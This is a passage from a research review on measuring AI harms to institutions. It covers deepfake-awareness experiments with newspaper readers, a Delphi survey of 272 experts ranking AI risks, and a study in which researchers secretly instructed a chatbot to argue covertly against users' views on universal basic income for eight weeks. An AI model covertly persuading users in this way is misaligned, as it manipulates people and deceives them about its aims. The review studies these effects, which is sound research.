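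The researchers also matched about 6,000 participants to records of their reading. In the three days after the quiz, the AI group visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the geography group, or one extra visit per person every nine days. The difference came from heavy readers and from stories about politics and the economy. From the sixth day on, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

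The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, roughly 3% of the AI group had cancelled, compared with 4% of the geography group. But the quiz had not changed how much people said they were willing to pay for news.

Campante and colleagues explain why people might trust a newspaper less and use it more. Readers want accurate information, and AI fakes make every source less accurate, but they affect a newspaper that checks its material less than a source that doesn't. Suppose a newspaper makes two errors in every 100 stories and a social media feed makes ten. Fakes add ten more errors to the feed but only one to the newspaper, so the feed now makes 20 and the newspaper three. A reader has reason to trust the newspaper slightly less, but also more reason to choose it over the feed.

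The AI quiz tested the effect of learning how hard fakes are to spot, not the effect of being deceived, since people knew that some of the pictures might be AI-generated. It was also much harder than the geography quiz, so failing could in itself have changed people's behaviour. Within the geography group, the researchers found no difference between people who found their quiz hard and people who found it easy, but this comparison was not randomised.

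About 94% of the participants were subscribers, and most already gave the paper the highest possible rating, so the results are weak evidence about people who distrust newspapers. Light readers in the study did not increase their visits. The newspaper also had an interest in the outcome. One of the four researchers works there, and the team estimates that the higher retention is worth €456,000 a year.

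A follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining effect on concern or on trust in any source. The survey used a different sample, and its respondents rated the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at 2.997 out of 3, so people who doubt the newspaper seem to have rarely answered.

*Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante et al., 2025) registers a larger experiment that the same team has run with about 150,000 subscribers. One group received an email containing an article with a quiz that taught them to recognise AI-made videos, another received an ordinary article, and a third received no email. The main outcomes are reading and subscriptions, so the trial may show whether the commercial benefit holds up but not whether trust changes. The registry has no results yet.

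### When selective reliance is a harm

Whether the German readers became more selective depends on the measure. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and in TikTok fell by almost the same number of points, so the gap between them barely changed. But as a share of its starting level, trust in TikTok fell about twelve times as much. The reading records are clearer evidence of selectivity, because people spent more time with a source that checks its stories.

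On that evidence, the quiz probably did these readers no harm. Their trust in social media, already low, fell slightly at a time when fakes there were becoming harder to spot. Their trust in a careful newspaper also fell, which is a loss if the paper was as accurate as before, but they didn't act on their lower trust. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* describes two experiments with a similar pattern, in which news coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more.

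Doubt can also lead people to worse sources. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who grow sceptical of the mainstream media turn to alternative channels, and examines how believing that the news contains misinformation might contribute to this. A reader who already thinks that newspapers lie could take the same AI quiz, conclude that only a favourite commentator is honest, and so also rely on fewer sources, but less accurate ones.

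The comparison with newspapers only partly applies to most public institutions, because a resident who doubts the local court can't switch to another one the way someone who doubts TikTok can turn to a newspaper. Selective reliance could still help if people check with the institution itself, for example by looking up a judgment on the court's website after seeing a suspicious video about it. It becomes harmful when people doubt something without checking it, as many did with the genuine Romney clip, or when they can't afford the reliable source.

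### Campaigns and covert persuasion

The German experiment is about the press, and its results may not carry over to elections, courts or science. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) describes an experiment in the United States and the United Kingdom on whether people consider it legitimate for political campaigns to contact voters with AI. It reports that people viewed outreach less favorably when it tried to persuade, and also when it used AI. This may not mean that they trust elections less, because voters can think badly of a campaign and still trust the officials who count the votes.

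An experiment on courts could measure trust more directly by showing half of the participants a news report about a judge who caught a forged exhibit, then asking all of them whether they would believe a judgment on the court's website. A third group could read that the judge had missed the forgery, which would separate the effect of the fraud from the effect of the court's response.

All of these experiments involve one brief exposure, while many people now talk to chatbots every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested longer exposure. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue for eight weeks against some participants' views on universal basic income (a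 regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

The study measured people's opinion of universal basic income, not their trust in any institution. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved that opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21. The 1-point effect could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

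Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot mentioned universal basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Velez and colleagues had already added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named the policy, and people had two or three such conversations on average. They therefore saw roughly 130 such words in eight weeks, compared with 212 in a single typical open conversation.

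The amount of text doesn't explain the whole gap, because the open conversation was still about six times as effective per word. Timing may explain some of the rest, since Velez and colleagues measured opinion immediately after the open conversation but often weeks after a covert mention. In a separate test on opinions about social media, about 60% of a chatbot's effect remained after three weeks. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times as large as the covert effect.

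More exposure to persuasive conversations did not change people's opinions more. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many opportunities the chatbot would have to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78, but the two groups' opinions moved by about the same amount. The weekly surveys also didn't show the effect growing over time.

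Velez and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the chatbot, and the covert arguments did not detectably change the answers. But people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. Some users therefore noticed something, and a company whose chatbot made covert arguments might lose customers.

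A more forceful attempt could have a larger effect, because the researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild and did not train the model to persuade. But they chose an issue on which many people have no firm opinion, so covert persuasion about a well-known candidate might have even less effect. They also point out that a 1-point shift could matter in a close election.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with a chatbot made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that a chatbot could make them more confident. If the same were true of beliefs about courts or elections, a chatbot might lower trust in them more easily than it could restore it. The result may not carry over, though, because confidence in one's own opinion of housing policy is different from confidence in a court.

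### What short experiments cannot show

Whether small effects accumulate depends on how fast they fade. Suppose each fake that a person sees lowers their trust by 0.05 standard deviations, and they see one every week. If a constant share of the effect survives from each week to the next, the total loss eventually settles at:

total loss = effect of one fake ÷ (1 − share that survives each week)

| Share that survives each week | Total loss, in standard deviations |
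|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 1.00 |

An experiment that measures trust once, a few minutes after the fake, would give the same result in all four cases. The formula also assumes that the twentieth fake does as much damage as the first. It may do less if people get used to fakes, or more if several together convince them that nothing is reliable. The German follow-up suggests that one quiz has no lasting effect on trust, and Velez and colleagues found no sign that effects on opinions accumulate, but neither study repeatedly exposed people to fakes about an institution.

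An experiment also measures how people respond before people and institutions have had time to adapt. Ternovski and colleagues suggest that familiarity with deepfakes may weaken the effect of warnings. A court could start digitally signing its recordings so that anyone can check them, and viewers could learn to look for the signature. A politician who learns that voters believe video could falsely dismiss mainly written reports and sound recordings as fake.

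The hardest effects to measure are those on people who never see a fake. An experiment compares people who saw one with people who didn't, so it misses any harm that both groups share. Suppose news about deepfakes has lowered everyone's trust in courts by five percentage points, and seeing a deepfake lowers it by one more. The experiment would find a drop of one point, even though trust had fallen by six points among people who saw the deepfake. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, cites an eight-country survey in which 84% of people were concerned about AI-made fake content, so most people in any comparison group have probably heard the warnings.

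Researchers could compare whole towns instead of individuals, because news and gossip spread mostly within a town. But 40 towns with 1,000 residents each would give an effective sample size closer to 40 than to 40,000, and researchers could not ethically spread fakes about real judges in half of the towns.

Even that design would miss some of the people harmed if it measured only residents' trust. Suppose a tenant records a landlord making an illegal threat, and the judge, who has read about voice cloning, gives the recording little weight. The tenant loses a good case because of fakes that other people made. A survey might not detect this harm, because the tenant may never have seen a deepfake and the judge may trust the court as much as ever.

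## How measurements affect the ranking of AI risks

Surveys and experiments leave the size of most institutional harm uncertain, but regulators, companies and funders still have to decide which AI risks to deal with first. They usually rank risks by multiplying the likelihood of the harm by its severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes this rule from ISO 31000, an international risk management standard. According to the paper, the standard also advises organisations to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm.

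### Likelihood times impact

The rule is:

expected harm = probability × size

Suppose a government department can afford to tackle only one of three risks next year: payment fraud, a computer failure, or a flood of false comments like the one in the invented case. The table shows two ways of valuing the harm from the false comments.

| Risk | Probability | Size | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
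| Payment fraud | 10% | $50 million | $5 million |
| Computer failure | 50% | $4 million | $2 million |
| Flooded consultation, counting only staff time | 20% | $13,000 | $2,600 |
| Flooded consultation, if a false summary is as bad as losing $30 million | 20% | $30 million | $6 million |

The flood ranks last if the department counts only staff time, and first if it thinks a false picture of public opinion is as bad as losing $30 million. Nobody has measured which valuation is closer to the truth. The department would also struggle to justify the 20% figure, since undiscovered floods leave no record. The flood can appear in the same table as the fraud only because somebody has expressed its harm in dollars.

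Dividing effort in proportion to expected harm can misdirect money even when the harm estimates are accurate, because some risks are easier to reduce than others. Suppose fraud is expected to cause $5 million in losses and computer failures $2 million. If $1 million of work would prevent a tenth of the fraud losses, it would save $500,000. If the same money would prevent four-fifths of the losses from computer failures, it would save $1.6 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they ranked perceived danger and did not ask experts which remedies would work or what they would cost.

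### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then change their answers. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries who had worked on AI risks or published research about them. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

The survey covered the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository's domain taxonomy. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 rated environmental harm, 71 rated false information and 163 rated lack of transparency.

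For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They used the ten-category scale described earlier, and MIT FutureTech told them to choose the highest level that applied. If AI falsehoods caused a few minor injuries, cost $200 million and slightly damaged elections, for example, the outcome would be level 4 because of the financial loss. Experts did this twice, once assuming "business as usual" and once assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

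These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe (level 5) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
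| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, an AI system's own aims, or accidents. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, only five stayed above 10%. False information was not among those five, but like every other risk it stayed at 5% or more. These percentages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. These biases would affect the ranking less than the percentages, unless specialists in some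 fields overestimate more than specialists in others.

Slattery, one of the researchers, also plays down the percentages. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Slattery as saying that these are risks experts think are "worth paying attention to now", not things that will definitely happen.

### Three information risks

Three of the 24 risks concern information, but only false information appears in the table. It is not misuse, because Saeri and colleagues define it as falsehoods that AI systems generate or spread inadvertently. Deliberate deception comes under "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which covers attempts to manipulate politics and public opinion. "Loss of consensus reality" means that personalised AI misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts. Neither of the last two risks reached the top five, so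 neither can have a mean severity above 3.44. With pragmatic efforts, each has a chance of catastrophe between 5% and 10%.

The survey also asked everyone to choose up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them, and the experts' choices put the risks in a different order.

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
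| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are well above that. False information drops out of the top five. The order within this list means little, because a difference of half a percentage point represents only one or two people.

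Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations for such gaps between concern and severity. One is that some risks are more salient than others. Experts scored the severity only of risks they knew about but could vote for any of the 24, so someone who works on medical software might vote for disinformation after reading about it in the news. The other is that experts worried about something the severity scale does not fully capture. For example, an expert who expects people to agree on fewer facts can vote for that risk, although the scale mentions trust only at its catastrophic level.

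Severity is the better guide if the first explanation is right, and concern is better if the second is. Anyone could test the first with the study's public data. If salience is the cause, experts who did not rate loss of consensus reality should have voted for it more often than those who did.

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but only twentieth for severity, which favours the second explanation. One expert who was worried about it wrote that it "evolves silently". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to picture a severe security failure than a severe gradual change in society. Concern can also depend on whether someone expects others to ignore a risk. One expert voted for loss of human agency partly because it seemed likely to be "highly neglected".

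The way a taxonomy divides risks also affects how many votes each one receives. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts chose disinformation, loss of consensus reality or both, depending on how many chose both. If the survey had combined the two into a single risk, that risk might well have ranked first.

### How the scoring changes the order

Mean severity treats the five levels as evenly spaced numbers. A risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm therefore has the same mean, 3, as a risk with an even chance of causing level 1 or level 5 harm. By the anchors for physical harm, the first risk would kill at most 99 people and the second would kill more than 500,000 on average. The financial loss would be at most $100 million for the first and at least $50 billion on average for the second.

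A similar but much less extreme effect appears in the survey. False information has almost the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities, but a much lower chance of catastrophe. Its mean is high because experts expected false information to do more harm short of a catastrophe. Across levels 1 to 4 alone, mean severity is about 3.2 for false information and 3.1 for dangerous capabilities.

The charts in MIT's *Delphi findings* rank risks by their chance of catastrophe unless the reader selects another measure, such as mean severity. By default, then, false information ranks seventh at best, behind the other four risks in the top five, governance failure (about 14%), and AI that pursues its own goals (about 17%). Without disputing any expert's answer, a funder who cares most about preventing disasters can reasonably use this ranking, and one who cares about the damage expected in an ordinary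 year can use the mean.

Saeri and colleagues also concede that the anchors at each level "might not be equivalent". For example, authoritarian lock-in, a level 5 harm, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million at that level. If so, the scale gives the worst political outcome about a hundredth of its proper weight relative to deaths. Level 3 puts the undermining of democratic institutions alongside the death of one person, and an expert might think this gives the institutional harm far too little weight or far too much.

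Changing a single anchor on the scale can change how risks rank. In the first draft, a loss of $10 billion counted as catastrophic. After six people tested the draft, the researchers raised the figure to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. With the lower figure, experts could have rated those risks as certain to be catastrophic based on financial losses alone, regardless of their views on deaths or harm to democracy.

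The instruction to choose the highest level raises the ranking of broad risks, because they have more ways to reach level 5. Suppose a risk has independent 5% chances of causing catastrophic financial loss, destroying democratic norms and killing a million people. Its chance of causing at least one of these catastrophes is about 14%. A narrower risk with only a 10% chance of killing a million people would rank lower, even though it is twice as likely to cause those deaths. False information can affect money, health, rights and elections, so the instruction probably raises its ranking.

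### What the experts were scoring

The experts' written comments show how differently they understood the information risks. For false information, one pointed to the cost of scams, and another to wars and to fascist governments staying in power. For disinformation, one considered the democratic norms scale most relevant, while another gave almost no points to the lowest two levels because AI disinformation in the war between Russia and Ukraine had already caused deaths. The published score averages such answers, so it combines money, deaths and democracy without showing how much each contributed.

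The comment about scams also suggests how a diffuse harm can count as a catastrophe. The expert treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, apparently because losses at that rate reach $100 billion in five years, far more than any single scam causes. The survey asked about harm from each risk over five years, so experts could add up small losses, which a rater who scores one incident at a time cannot do. Any experts who instead imagined one huge disaster were answering a different question and may have given lower scores as a result.

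Some experts may also have counted harm that AI did not cause. When Slattery (2026) announced the results on a discussion forum in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk and not just AI. Grilo suggested that if they would barely change, people may just associate AI with existing dangers. One expert's comment on loss of consensus reality is consistent with this, since the expert included the cost of the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths from disagreements over COVID-19. AI may have made some of these worse, but it can't have caused the whole cost.

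Perlman asked Hartzog and Silbey the same question about the baseline. Leaving out the baseline changes the score little for deaths from an AI-designed virus, because that baseline is close to zero. It could change the score a great deal for the information risks, since political lies and distrust were common long before AI.

Separate scores also don't show how one risk leads to another. Slattery told Burnham that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", so its score partly repeats theirs. Damage to institutions can create other risks too. A court that can't tell real evidence from fake will be worse at punishing fraud, and a ranking might count the resulting increase in fraud under fraud, false information, both or neither.

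### Are unmeasured harms neglected?

According to one argument, people neglect harms they can't measure. If a harm leaves few records, officials have no figures for ranking it, so they rank it low, little money goes toward addressing it, and nobody pays for better records. The narrow reporting duties and sparse incident records described earlier support parts of this argument.

The Delphi study is evidence that harms can rank high without being well measured. Experts ranked false information fifth for severity, and disinformation and loss of consensus reality third and fourth for concern, without good measurements of any of them. They also considered information one of the three most vulnerable sectors, along with finance and national security.

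Poor measurement may have raised these scores, because experts have no reliable figures against which to check their estimates of the damage. Vague anchors such as "undermining of democratic institutions" can also move a score in either direction. An expert who thinks AI has already undermined an institution somewhere has reason to put all 100 points at level 3 or above, while one who thinks the phrase requires a national crisis might put most of the points lower. Better measurements could lower the ranking of the information risks, since general surveys have found no broad collapse of trust and most experiments with deepfakes have found small effects on it.

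But experts can give a risk a high score without doing anything about it. Whether society neglects a harm depends more on what people do about it, and the argument is stronger there. The same panel ranked false information among the worst risks, yet a company whose model floods a consultation with it probably has nothing to report under any of the AI laws discussed earlier. Researchers could test the argument further by checking whether, among risks of the same rank, more money is spent on reducing those with better records.

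The experts also focused more on broad dangers than on particular institutions. None of the 24 risks is damage to a court, a scientific journal or a public consultation. The survey put courts in the same sector as fire departments and city councils. It put civic and religious organisations in one sector with hotels, restaurants and hair salons, and experts rated that sector among the least vulnerable. One expert objected that civil society groups are highly sensitive to disinformation, which can cost them funding or provoke violence against them.

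The survey's list of actors had a similar gap, so the ratings can't show whether experts thought courts themselves were in danger. Experts rated AI users and the public as most vulnerable, and governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose models as most responsible for addressing the risks. A court that receives forged exhibits would count both as an affected stakeholder, like any member of the public, and as a body responsible for addressing the problem, because it enforces the law.

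The neglect argument is therefore weak for "misinformation" in general, which gets plenty of attention from experts. It is more convincing for specific damage to procedures, such as false comments or invented citations. This kind of damage is also the easiest for an auditor to measure.

### Rankings by type of harm, and ranges

The simplest way to handle the lack of a common unit is to have experts rank the 24 risks separately for deaths, financial loss, democratic norms and so on. Readers could then see whether false information came fifth because of scams or because of elections. The first drawback is the time this would take experts. Someone who rated every risk in both scenarios gave 48 sets of points, and ten categories of harm would make that 480. Saeri and colleagues kept their categories broad partly because the survey was already long.

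The main objection to separate rankings is that they do not show how to spend a single budget. If weapons rank first for deaths and disinformation ranks first for democratic norms, a minister with money for one programme must still choose between them. The minister's weighting of the two harms may then be less visible than the weighting in a combined scale, because nobody has to write it down. Separate rankings work better when different bodies have different jobs. An electoral commission, for example, can use the ranking for democratic norms without weighing those harms against deaths.

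Ranges would stop readers from treating small differences as real. The gap in the chance of catastrophe between power centralisation and false information is 5.2 percentage points, but a rough calculation from the two intervals puts it anywhere from −3 to 13, so the order of the two is uncertain. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is 8.7 points, with a range of about 2 to 15. Their intervals overlap slightly, but the difference is probably real. (Both calculations assume that different people rated the two risks, though some probably rated both.)

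Ranges matter most when a decision depends on whether an estimate exceeds a threshold. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and require action. The frameworks that Saeri and colleagues cite for this point cover dam safety, where engineers can estimate how many people live downstream. The estimate for false information is above 10%, at 12.8%, but its interval extends down to 8.9%. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and say that small changes to the anchors could move a risk across it.

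Ranges that reflect the full uncertainty may be too wide to be useful. If between 1 and 500 consultations a year are flooded, the expected harm varies by a factor of 500, even before considering how bad each flood is. A narrow range can be worse, because it may show only that experts agree. The intervals in the Delphi study reflect differences between respondents and would not reveal a mistake that all of them made.

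### Warning indicators and minimum protections

Officials could also agree in advance on a threshold for action, such as the 3% limit on invented citations suggested earlier. A court system could then act without having to compare the harm from invented citations with the harm from a cyberattack, and judges would set the threshold before a scandal caused public anger.

However, people can keep an indicator low without reducing the harm. If crossing 3% brings expensive new duties, a clerk who is unsure about a citation has a reason not to flag it. An outside auditor would reduce that temptation, but the indicator would still cover only the kinds of deception someone thought to count. A forger who cites real cases but submits a fake recording would leave the figure unchanged.

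Legislators can set minimum protections without estimating the harm. They could require every agency to confirm commenters' email addresses and every court to check citations. The reasoning is that a consultation should contain only real people's comments, whether floods of fake ones are common or rare. The Supreme Court similarly acted against a fraud in Hazel-Atlas without measuring the fraud's influence.

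These protections still have drawbacks, and legislators who refuse to estimate the harm can't tell whether the protections are worth them. Suppose a country holds 500 consultations a year with 2,000 real comments each, and 5% of genuine commenters never click the link in the confirmation email, so the country loses 50,000 genuine comments a year. Requiring the links looks worthwhile if they block 50 floods of 10,000 false comments each, but not if they block only one. The case for a minimum is strongest when it barely burdens honest people, as when software checks citations before a lawyer files a brief.

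### Putting a price on an institution

The last remedy is to estimate the harm in money, so that it can be compared with other harms in the same unit. Economists who want to value something that nobody buys, such as a clean river, sometimes ask people how much they would pay to protect it. A researcher could ask residents how much extra tax they would accept to keep false comments out of public consultations. If a million households would pay an average of $4 a year, the protection would be worth $4 million a year, and a department could compare that figure with the losses from payment fraud.

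The main objection is that the answers may not measure the value of the institution. Rich people can offer more than poor people, so a court that mostly serves tenants could seem worth less than one that serves companies. Respondents also often name similar amounts for very different quantities. If they would pay $4 to protect one consultation and $4 to protect a hundred, they are probably expressing general approval. Most people have never thought about what a consultation is worth to them, so a researcher who first described the invented flood would probably get a higher figure than one who did not.

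Better survey questions would also leave a disagreement of principle unresolved. A willingness-to-pay study adds up what individuals would pay, while Smuha holds that society's interest in its institutions is more than the sum of individual interests. Someone who believes that a poor defendant's right to a fair trial should not depend on what other people would pay for it would reject even a carefully calculated total as a measure of that right's value.

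A department can avoid some of these problems by working backwards from the cost of a remedy. Suppose confirmation emails cost $20,000 per consultation and would certainly prevent a flood. If the chance of a flood is 20%, the emails are worth buying when preventing a flood is worth more than $100,000. If the chance is one in 500, the break-even amount is $10 million. Officials can decide whether an honest consultation is worth more than the break-even amount without putting an exact price on it. They still need a better estimate of how often floods happen.
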